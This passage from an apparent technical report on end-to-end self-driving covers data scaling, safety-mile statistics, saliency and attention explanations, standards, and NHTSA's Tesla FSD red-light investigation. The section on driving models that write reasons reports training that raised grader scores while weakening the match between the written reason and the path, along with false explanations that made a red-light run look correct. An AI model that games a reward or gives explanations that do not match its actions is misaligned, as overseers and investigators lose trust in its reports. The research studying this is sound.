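At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.58, so 512 times as much data reduced the error by about 42%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000. According to the formula, even unlimited data would reduce it by less than a further 7%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because an earlier fit to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

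Part of the constant 0.543 is probably disagreement between drivers, which a network with a single output can't reproduce. Another part depends on the size of the network, so 0.543 is not a limit for all networks. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's error at 8,192 hours.

The error also varies between manoeuvres, which the average doesn't show. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. When trained on all the data, the smaller network had an error of 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. As the data increased, the error also fell more slowly for lane changes than for lane keeping, with an exponent of −0.348 compared with −0.413, and lane changes are far more common than events such as a ball on a motorway.

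When the networks drove in a simulator on two highway routes with little traffic, more data stopped helping much sooner. The average distance before the car left the road rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 kilometre. Using a larger network did not change this. Naumann and colleagues partly attribute this limit to the car drifting into unfamiliar positions, which extra recordings of good driving do little to correct.

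Still, 1 kilometre can't be a general limit, since PilotNet averaged about 500 kilometres on real highways. Bojarski and colleagues recall that PilotNet's performance often levelled off as they added data, then improved again after they found bugs or corrupt training examples. A plateau may therefore be better evidence about the training method than about the value of more data.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report from Waymo, used about 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance kept improving as a power law of the computing power used for training. The model should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset to make the best use of that computing power. However, the task was to predict the movements of road users and plan the car's own, not to steer from camera images. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that earlier studies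 trained networks only on the driver's actions, which are a sparse signal, and that networks benefit more from additional data when they also learn a world model. This fits Chen and colleagues' earlier doubt about how much a network can learn from a steering angle.

The best evidence on unusual situations comes from Holtz and colleagues. When they added up to 8,000 simulated scenes to their diffusion planner's training data, its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 55% to 73%. Only the planner trained on more data learned to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. But they built each added route around one scenario and sampled the scenarios uniformly, so emergency vehicles were far more common in the training data than on any road. The result shows that a network can learn to handle rare events from enough examples, but it doesn't show that ordinary driving would provide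 enough of them.

### How many miles would prove that a system is safe

The number of test miles needed to show that a car is safe follows from the same reasoning as the 1/ε rule. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is below r, testers need a distance without a death that a system at exactly that rate would complete only 5% of the time:

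$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. The US road safety agency's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 250 million. Any rate between 1.0 and 1.3 gives a requirement of between 230 and 300 million miles, so the choice of year makes little difference.

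Even a system twice as safe as the average driver could easily fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate itself to within about 20% takes even more driving. Testers need to observe around 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The calculation applies equally to modular and end-to-end systems, and it assumes that the system doesn't change while the miles are being counted. When engineers retrain the whole network to fix one problem, its behaviour may change in other situations too, so strictly speaking the mile count starts again. The national death rate covers all kinds of road. A system used only on motorways should have to beat the lower rate there, and showing that it does takes more miles.

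Customers' cars can cover the distance much faster than a test fleet. A million cars averaging 30 miles a day would cover it in nine days. But if a person is supervising, the result measures the person and the system together. Measuring less serious events takes less driving, because an event 50 times as common as a death needs a fiftieth of the distance. That helps only if the system's minor crashes are a good guide to its fatal ones.

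PilotNet's progress from about 10 to about 500 kilometres between highway takeovers is impressive, but against these distances it is a long way from proof of safety. Bojarski and colleagues also describe a round trip of about 1,300 kilometres from New Jersey to North Carolina, with a single intervention on the highway despite stretches of heavy rain and night driving. One intervention is too few to determine the average distance between interventions, since it is compatible with anything from about 230 to more than 50,000 kilometres.

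Bojarski and colleagues count a takeover when a person has to take control to avoid a dangerous situation, which might not have led to a crash. Their simulator test was stricter and counted a failure whenever a wheel touched the edge of the lane, which human drivers often do without harm. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there is one death per 148 million kilometres. A system with a takeover every 500 kilometres would have about 295,000 takeovers over that distance. If only one in 295,000 would have ended in a death without the human, the system alone would be about as safe as an average driver. If it were one in 1,000, the system would be about 300 times as dangerous. The takeover figures don't reveal the actual share, because the human stepped in each time.

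The distance between takeovers can also make a system look safer than it is, because supervisors don't take over when they miss a danger, and they take over less often when they trust the system too much. So the figure is useful for comparing versions of one system under the same conditions, but it can't be converted into a death rate.

### Finding, generating and recognising rare situations

Ordinary driving contains few hazards per hour, so engineers can look for them deliberately. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and others showed in 2024 on the ONE-Drive dataset that adding rare scenarios improves a planner more than adding randomly chosen ones.

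*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a dataset filtered for events such as road closures, accidents and bad weather. It has 1,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or two and a half hours in total, and only half of the scenes are for training. The dataset also includes night driving, overtaking and lane changes as long-tail situations, although these are uncommon only in recordings and familiar to any driver. Filtering by chosen categories can miss rare situations that nobody thought to include.

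Generated scenes are cheaper than recorded ones, and producing them doesn't require a real crash. *FPD-Drive* (2026) added 158,800 artificial scenes to about 240,000 existing ones, using a program that generates driving videos from text descriptions, road maps and object positions. About 157,000 of the new scenes were left or right turns, so they mostly corrected a known imbalance.

It is less clear how much generated scenes help with real hazards. *OpenLongTail* (2026) compares real and generated recordings of rare events as extra training data, and tests the resulting planners in simulation at complex intersections, in roadworks, and around cyclists and unusual vehicles. Planners trained on two of the mixtures scored 0.736 and 0.748 on average, and both had a collision rate of 5.6%. One collision in 18 scenes would give the same rate, so differences between mixtures may depend on very few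 events.

Artificial scenarios are also useful for testing. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents over 50 types of unusual situation and more than 230 test scenarios built from them. Some test whether the car avoids a collision, and others test whether it follows a police officer's instructions or uses the horn when appropriate. The scenarios cover much more than lane keeping, but people had to think of each type, and 50 types are few if the long tail has thousands.

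A car could at least try to detect when it can't handle a situation that nobody anticipated. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a diffusion planner that generates 128 candidate paths for each frame. They calculated a speed from each path and made the car brake when the speeds varied by more than a set threshold.

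On one simulated benchmark, this rule raised the driving score by 1.7% and prevented about one collision with another vehicle every 20 kilometres. On a harder benchmark, these collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the overall score did not rise because the car ran out of time more often. A lower threshold made the car brake so much that it completed less of its routes.

Disagreement between candidates is an unreliable sign that a situation is unfamiliar. At an ordinary junction, half the candidates may go and half may wait because drivers in the training data did both. If the object ahead is of a kind absent from the training data, all 128 may drive on, because nothing in training taught the network to treat it as an obstacle. Braking is also not always the safe response to uncertainty, as the ball on the motorway shows.

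## Explaining and checking a steering decision

Proving safety by counting deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so engineers and authorities would like a more direct way to check a network's decisions. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) lists passengers, insurance companies, law enforcement and developers among those who need to understand what triggered a car's behaviour.

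People need explanations of a steering decision for different purposes. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know which part of the system to change. An authority that approves vehicles needs evidence about thousands of situations rather than an account of one. After a crash, an investigator has to establish whether the car detected the victim and when it braked, so that a court can assign responsibility. A driver who may have to take over needs a short message a few seconds in advance. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites a study in which people reacted faster with four seconds' warning than with seven, but took over less well.

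A steering angle is little use for explaining or checking a steering decision. The log could show the same curvature, −0.01 per metre, whether the car was following a left-hand bend, passing a parked van or heading for a low sun.

### How NVIDIA's saliency maps work

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for making these maps that is fast enough to run on the test car's own computer. The method uses the activations of the convolutional layers, which are the numbers their filters compute. One filter's activations form a grid called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs.

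1. For each of the five convolutional layers, the program averages all the feature maps into one.
2. It enlarges the averaged map of the last layer to the size of the map before it, by spreading each value over the patch it came from.
3. It multiplies the two maps point by point.
4. It enlarges the result and multiplies it by the next earlier map, and continues until it reaches the size of the camera image.
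5. It rescales the final map so that its values run from 0 to 1.

The early layers have fine detail but react to almost any edge, while the late layers are coarser and more selective. Suppose an early layer has an activation of 0.8 at both a lane marking and a tree, and a late layer has 0.9 at the marking and 0.1 at the tree. Multiplying the two layers' activations gives 0.72 at the marking and 0.08 at the tree, so the marking stays bright and the tree nearly disappears.

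On NVIDIA's example images, the maps marked lane lines, the lower edges of cars and the grass beside a road, but left out a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without lane lines, they marked the parked cars that showed the edge of the road. They also marked a half-hidden construction vehicle, a type the engineers believed was absent from the training data.

### The test with shifted pixels

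A plausible map may still be wrong, so Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the marked regions controlled the steering. They selected every pixel above a threshold in the map and widened the resulting regions by 30 pixels, a figure they had found by trial. They then shifted the selected regions, the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in steering over 200 images.

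Shifting the marked regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the maps usually find the parts of the image the network uses to determine the car's position on the road. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the paper doesn't report how much of the image the widened regions covered. If they covered most of the road, almost any map would give this result. A median over 200 images also doesn't show which individual images had a wrong map, and those images would matter most in a crash investigation.

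The method is also limited because its five steps leave out the three fully connected layers that turn the features into a curvature. If someone reversed the sign of the network's output, the car would steer the wrong way on every bend, but the map would stay the same.

So a map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not why it steered as it did. The map would probably mark the obstacle in the middle of the road whether the network passes on the left, passes on the right, or averages the two and drives into it. A map would also have been a poor way to find the fault in NVIDIA's simulator, because a marked lamp post looks reasonable whether the network used the post's position or its distortion.

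### Blacking out what the network attends to

Kim and Canny made the map part of the steering calculation. Their network divides the image into a 10 by 20 grid and gives each position an attention weight, with the 200 weights adding up to 1. It multiplies the image features by these weights before it computes the curvature, so a position with a weight near zero can hardly affect the steering.

A high attention weight doesn't prove that a position matters, however. Kim and Canny explain that the network has to attend to everything that might be relevant, such as bushes in a place where road signs often stand, before later layers determine what is there. They therefore added a test that draws 500 random points, more of them where attention is high, and groups them into blobs. It blacks out one blob at a time in the camera image, measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes, and removes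 the blob from the map if it makes no difference.

This test removed 62% of the highlighted regions in recordings from comma.ai and 58% in recordings from a Hyundai research centre because they had no effect on steering. That is a strong reason not to trust a heat map that nobody has tested this way.

The test can also remove too much from the map. If the left and right lane markings each contain enough information to steer by, blacking out either one changes the steering little, so the map may omit both even though the network needs at least one. A black patch on the road is also unlike the images the network was trained on, so it may change the steering for reasons unrelated to what it covers.

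Tests that realistically remove an object from a scene come closer to explaining why the car acted. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe one in which deleting a pedestrian changed the command from "stop" to "go". This shows that the pedestrian was necessary for the stop in that scene, but not whether the car would also stop for a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

### Explanations from a second network

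Most passengers would find an explanation in words more useful than a heat map. In *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2023) trained a network to answer questions such as "Why is the car turning to the left?" A different network, trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator, did the driving. The researchers took 250 frames from its drives and wrote the answers themselves.

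The answering network receives the image and the question, but no information about the calculation that produced the steering. Its answer is a guess at a good reason for the action, like one a passenger might make. The training data also had only one answer for each of five questions, so a network could learn the right answers without using the image. For example, the explanation for every left turn that was not at a junction was that the road was bending to the left.

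In their later study, Atakishiyev and colleagues questioned a much larger model, Video-LLaVA, about six driving scenes. Its answers to three ordinary questions were correct. When they asked why a car was turning left, although it was turning right, the model's answer was that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. In another scene, its answer mentioned a red light where there was no traffic light. When a car drove through a red light, its explanation was that the light had turned green. The researchers chose these scenes and questions to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such errors happen. But the error about the car running a red light is the worst kind for an investigator, because the false explanation makes a dangerous action look correct.

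### Paths and lane edges

By 2020, PilotNet predicted the edges of the lane as well as a path, even on roads without painted lines. A screen in the car showed the path to the safety driver. Showing the path is the most useful of these methods for someone who may have to take over. The driver can see that a path leads into a barrier before the car gets there, without knowing why the network predicted it.

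Engineers can also compare the predicted lane edges with the real ones. If a predicted edge is a metre off, the fault is probably in how the network detects the road. If the edges are right and the path is wrong, the fault is more likely in the choice of path. This comparison can only suggest where the fault is, because PilotNet computes both outputs from shared features and doesn't derive the path from the edges. In Chen and colleagues' direct perception system, the controller receives only the predicted distances and the car's speed, so a wrong distance does cause the steering that follows from it.

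### Models that write a reason before they act

Since 2025, several developers have built driving models that write out their reasoning before they output a path. These vision-language-action models combine camera images, text and driving in one system. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a model that writes a short reason, such as nudging right to avoid construction barriers. A second part of the model then uses the images, the car's recent motion and the written reason to turn random noise into a path for about the next six seconds.

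Human annotators wrote some of the reasons in the training data, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest, all from recordings of the drives. When a driver reacts to something, the key moment is usually half a second before the reaction begins, and the annotators may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before that moment. This rule is meant to keep the model from learning to justify a decision with something that happened afterwards. It is a sensible precaution, but the reasons are still inferred by observers rather than given by the drivers.

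Training with reasons improved the driving. On difficult recordings, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 for a version trained only on paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases instead of 17%. Writing the reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed for each decision.

None of this guarantees that the path follows from the stated reason. The part of the model that computes the path also receives the images and the car's motion, so it can ignore the text, just as a network with a command input can ignore the command. NVIDIA's engineers measured how well the path matched the text with a program that translates the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the actions in the text. They then tried several reinforcement learning rewards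 on a small version of the model.

| Training | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Match between reason and path (0–1) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reward for reasoning and match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reward for reasoning, match and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

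The second row matters most to anyone who wants to rely on such explanations. The grading model rated the reasons much higher, but the path matched them less often. Adding a reward for matching raised the match score well above its starting point. Part of that gain may come from wording. The reward is zero whenever the program can't recognise the intended action, so training also favoured phrases that the program recognises.

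### Does the path depend on the stated reason?

A model's written reason can match the path it plans without having influenced it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compares models trained with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning hardly changed their planning scores, while leaving out the car's motion and the navigation information lowered them a lot. The study concludes that the reasoning is probably a by-product of training. But because the models were trained separately, the experiment doesn't show whether a given model acts on the reasoning it has just written.

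*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by editing the text of four trained models before they computed the path. In one edit, "nudge left" because of a truck on the right became "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. The table gives the average distance the path moved, in metres. The two text columns leave out the movement that a harmless rewording also caused.

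| Model | Reason deleted | Decision in the reason changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION (different scenes) | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

The outputs of AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was missing than when it had the opposite meaning. For ORION, reversing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5's output did depend on the text's meaning, and more consistently than that of Alpamayo-R1, whose released version had no reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the link between the text's meaning and the output.

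Manalu and colleagues call the link between the stated decision and the path weak even in Alpamayo-1.5, because changing the decision moved the path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. This is a harsh standard, because even a model whose path fully followed its text would move the path by only a metre or so when "nudge left" became "nudge right", whereas blanking the cameras removes its whole view of the road.

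They also checked unedited outputs in which the text named a direction. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give. The Alpamayo figures may understate how well the text matched the path, because the test counts only the side on which the path ends. At 60 km/h, a car on a bend with a radius of 500 metres moves about 10 metres sideways in six seconds. If the text describes moving half a metre within the lane, the bend determines the side on which the path ends. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, so its text probably described real turns more often.

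In another test, the researchers erased the object that a model's text had given as the reason for its path. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path didn't always match the new text. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but don't count them.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. A model's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of its paths (−0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, while a general-purpose model from the family it builds on reached 71%. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so Alpamayo-1.5 may have scored low partly because it had become worse at answering questions in the required format.

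In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with text that called for different behaviour, and the path stayed the same. Manalu and colleagues found that the path did respond. Their result deserves more weight because it comes from a set of 349 driving events.

Developers are trying to strengthen the link between a model's written reason and the path it chooses. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that is positive if a model assigns its chosen path a higher probability with the written reason than without it. A model can earn this reward by writing a reason that guides its choice, or one that merely fits a path it would have chosen anyway.

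Another option is to compare the text with the path while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) says this is hard because the text refers to things in the scene, such as a cyclist to yield to, while the path is a list of coordinates. A monitor has to locate the cyclist before it can tell whether the car is yielding. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), such methods measure or encourage agreement, but guarantees still come mainly from rule-based programs outside these models.

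### The dispute over explainability

In their 2020 retrospective, Bojarski and colleagues accept the loss of "fine-grained explainability" in exchange for high performance. They attribute the complexity of a large network to the task itself, because people can't spell out the rules they use to recognise a road. On a highway bridge near their office, for example, hand-written rules could handle the first stretch but would probably fail 50 metres further on, where repeated repairs have left a confusing pattern of patches.

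Atakishiyev and colleagues consider explanations essential for public trust and argue that they can also make driving safer. In one of their examples, security researchers put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla misread the limit as 85 and accelerated. If the dashboard had shown that the car was accelerating because the limit was 85, a passenger could have intervened.

Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss a scenario in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it. In a survey of 296 people, 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that such a car keep a log of its actions and the explanations for them, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

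These positions conflict less than they seem to. Bojarski and colleagues are referring to a full account of how the network computes its output, which nobody has produced for a large steering network. Atakishiyev and colleagues want an understandable explanation of particular decisions, and the evidence suggests that this needn't make driving worse. On three sets of recordings, Kim and Canny's networks with attention had average steering errors between 1.18 and 4.19 degrees, about the same as those of similar networks without it. Alpamayo-R1 drove better with written reasons than without them. Kim and Canny claim that Chen and colleagues' intermediate distances reduce control accuracy by 40% or more, but in Chen and colleagues' own test in traffic, only the system with those distances avoided collisions.

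It is harder to tell whether the explanations are true. Atakishiyev and colleagues acknowledge that wrong explanations can damage trust, but a wrong explanation that increases trust is more dangerous, because a reassured driver intervenes less. Their argument for a safety benefit also rests on case studies rather than a measured reduction in crashes. In both cases, most of the benefit would come from simpler records. The passenger needs to see the speed limit the car has read, and Molly's family needs to know whether the car detected her and when it braked. A model's written explanation adds little to these records and could mislead a court, because it may not describe what determined the car's actions.

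### What the safety standards require

To get a vehicle approved, a manufacturer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. Explaining a few decisions isn't enough. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover different parts of the argument.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts a network's weights. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D, with D the most serious. They then derive safety requirements and divide them among the parts of the system. They test single parts first and work up to the whole vehicle. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) says the standard was written with deterministic software in mind.

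ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as an intact camera and network that fail to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that trigger such failures and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Most steering network failures are of this kind.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a convincing claim that there is no unreasonable risk. The document concentrates on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It sets goals for manufacturers without specifying how to verify that they have been met.

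Requirements are hard to trace in a single network that maps camera images to steering. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace each software safety requirement to the software's architecture, while ISO 21448 only calls traceability "desirable". In a modular system, engineers can assign the requirement to recognise pedestrians to the detector, but PilotNet has no separate part for it because the same weights serve every purpose.

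ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't remove this difficulty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable requirements for the AI component. If that component does all the driving, its requirement is almost the same as the vehicle's, and checking it requires driving the enormous distances Kalra and Paddock calculated.

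Steering networks are also hard to test by component. Testers can show with 95% confidence that a pedestrian detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000 by presenting it with about 30,000 pedestrians without a miss. They can't run this test on a steering network, because it has no output for "pedestrian". If it drives straight on, it may have overlooked a person at the kerb, or it may have learned that people at the kerb usually stay there. Testing individual filters wouldn't show which, because nobody can say what the correct output of a single filter is.

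Engineers can use a modular system's log to find where a fault lies. If the log shows that the detector found a pedestrian at 30 metres and the planner failed to brake, they can repair the planner and test it again. With a single network, they can only guess at the cause from a saliency map. They can retrain the whole network, but then they have to repeat the earlier tests.

Modular systems share some of these problems, because their detectors are usually neural networks too. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite four difficulties that machine learning causes under ISO 26262: repeated training on the same data can give different results, training data can't include every dangerous situation, a measured error rate may not hold on the road, and people can't interpret the model. All four apply to a pedestrian detector, but unlike an end-to-end steering network, it has a narrow task with an answer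 that can be checked.

None of the three documents bans end-to-end driving. A manufacturer can base more of its safety case on the behaviour of the whole vehicle, as ISO 21448 allows, and apply ISO 26262 in full to the hardware and ordinary software around the network. It can also add a separate emergency brake with its own requirements and tests, which makes part of the safety case traceable without requiring an explanation of the network. However, the brake only covers hazards it can detect, and it can't correct the steering if the network drifts smoothly into the wrong lane.

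## End-to-end systems on public roads and their crash investigations

The driving systems in use in 2026 differ in how much of the driving a single network handles. Tesla, Wayve, comma.ai, NVIDIA and Waymo all train large networks that turn sensor data into a driving command or a planned path. None of these networks computes a single steering command from a single image, as NVIDIA's 2016 network did, but some are much closer to that design than others.

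### What the networks receive and what can overrule them

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the closest to an end-to-end system on public roads. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Tesla later made the same change for motorways. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that the network receives camera video, the car's own motion, sound and navigation data, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. This is still behaviour reflex (mapping inputs directly to driving actions), but with far better inputs. They include the route and up to 30 seconds of history, which indicate where the driver wants to go and whether the car has already begun to overtake. Tesla's public descriptions do not specify whether a separate program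 can reject the network's commands.

Comma.ai's openpilot runs on a device that owners fit to cars of many makes. Its network receives video from two forward-facing cameras and outputs a planned path, which ordinary code converts into a curvature. According to comma.ai's safety documentation, a separate microcontroller checks every command sent to the car and enforces limits on steering and acceleration. The driver can always take over by pressing the brake.

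This check prevents sudden swerves, but it uses no camera images. In the earlier motorway example, the drifting car's path had a curvature of 0.0001 per metre. At 108 km/h, that produces a sideways acceleration of 0.09 metres per second squared, less than a hundredth of gravity, so no limit on harsh steering would stop the drift.

Wayve also trains a single network to turn sensor input into a driving plan, but it lets carmakers choose the sensors. The prototype that Nissan showed in 2025 had 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Nissan combines Wayve's software with its own lidar-based collision avoidance and plans to start selling cars with both systems in the 2027 financial year. Nissan didn't explain in its announcement which system takes priority if they conflict.

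NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which a person must supervise, runs an end-to-end network and a conventional modular system in parallel. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2026 that an evaluator checks whether the network can handle the situation and, if not, switches to the conventional system. The car has radar as well as cameras.

Waymo's robotaxis are the furthest from a steering regressor. In December 2025 the company described a model with one part that combines camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model that helps with unusual scenes, and another part that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Training can adjust the parts together, but they exchange explicit objects and lane data as well as learned features. A separate layer in the car checks each path before the car follows it.

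The label "end-to-end" is little help in predicting how a car will fail. If Waymo's network proposes a path through a parked van, another program has a chance to reject it, whereas openpilot relies on the driver to notice such a mistake.

### Mobileye's objection

In 2024, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who run Mobileye, again argued against relying on end-to-end learning alone. One of their arguments is that a network trained by imitation can't distinguish common behavior from correct behavior. Many drivers roll through stop signs, so a network that copies them will too. Engineers can remove those clips from the training data, but then they are writing the rule "stop at stop signs" into the data selection instead of the car's program.

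They also object to using learning for tasks that have an exact method. A language model multiplies long numbers more reliably if it can call a calculator, and a car can calculate a safe following distance instead of learning it. Their third argument is that a network trained on cameras and radar together may rely on whichever sensor makes training easiest and learn too little from the other for it to serve as a backup.

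Mobileye uses learned networks too, but wants several systems to check each other. Ordinary majority voting doesn't work for this, because three sound systems could propose passing on the left, passing on the right and braking. Mobileye's alternative has a primary system that proposes a plan, a guardian that judges only whether the plan is safe, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects it. A dangerous plan gets through only if at least two of the three make a mistake. If each fails independently with probability p, that happens with probability

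$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 3p^2$$

If p is one in a thousand, the result is about three in a million. As in Mobileye's 2016 argument, nearly all of the benefit depends on the failures being independent.

Elluswamy replies for Tesla that people can't write down the trade-offs in driving. Going round a large puddle may mean briefly entering the oncoming lane. Whether that is sensible depends on the visibility and the traffic, and he thinks a network can learn this judgment better from human drivers than from a formula. Like NVIDIA's engineers, he also objects to the information lost between perception and planning. For example, it is hard to express in a list of detected objects that some birds on the road are about to cross and others intend to stay there.

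Wayve reported in 2025 that its end-to-end network, developed on British roads, needed only 500 hours of extra American data to drive about as well in the United States. A modular system, by contrast, might need new rules for new signs and junctions.

These are good replies to the claim that learned systems can't cope with variety, but they don't address Mobileye's main concern, which is how to get from a system that usually drives well to one that almost never makes a fatal mistake. A network that has learned when to drive round a puddle may still need a guardian system to prevent such mistakes.

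### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self Driving system on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.88 million Teslas and lists 58 incidents. Fourteen of these were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

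In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles, in some cases after first coming to a complete stop. NHTSA also had 18 complaints and a media report about cars that didn't stop fully, didn't stay stopped, or failed to detect or display the right signal. Another 22 reports concerned cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. In 11 reports, cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Some reports fall into more than one group.

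Driver inattention doesn't explain why a car begins a traffic violation, though it may explain why the driver didn't prevent it. Ambiguity about what to do is unlikely to explain driving through a red light, because drivers going straight mostly agree that they should wait. It is more plausible that the network learned the wrong cue. Cars in the next lane often start moving when the light turns green, so a network could learn to start when they do. That rule would send the car through a red light if only the next lane had a green arrow.

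Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a problem at that location, such as an unusual signal layout or a map error. Tesla has since taken action there, which may have fixed the problem at that intersection without fixing whatever made the network vulnerable to it.

Going straight on from a turn-only lane looks more like the old difficulty with navigation commands. A network trained mostly on cars in the correct lane has had few examples of the route conflicting with the lane marking. If the log shows a route instruction to go straight on, this conflict is likely. If the route matched the lane, investigators have to look for another cause, such as the network failing to recognise the arrow on the road.

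NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, asks for much of the evidence that would help distinguish between these explanations. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. For every crash, Tesla must supply a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that shows how the system classified the signals and lane markings, whether that classification conflicted with the map, what the system planned to do, what it displayed, and what the driver did with the steering wheel and pedals.

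How the system classified the light would suggest whether it misidentified the light or identified it correctly but made the wrong decision. As with PilotNet's lane edges, this is only a clue, because the output that draws a red light on the screen may not be the one that determines the acceleration. Engineers could test the explanation about neighbouring cars by editing those cars out of the recording and running the network again.

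Collecting the evidence has been slow. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that in January Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, because a keyword search had returned many unrelated items. After that, Tesla expected to analyse ten incidents a week. At that rate, the 80 complaints and reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks if each describes a different incident. The agency moved the deadline for most answers to 23 February, and Tesla expected to ask for more time. The Next Web later reported that the company had delayed its responses twice.

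As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that NHTSA has upgraded or closed the investigation, or that it has led to a recall.

The agency is also examining whether drivers had a fair chance to intervene. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible. But some cars appear to have moved into an oncoming lane with little warning, and even an attentive driver can't correct a manoeuvre that is over before they can recognise it and react.

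### Glare, fog and missing warnings

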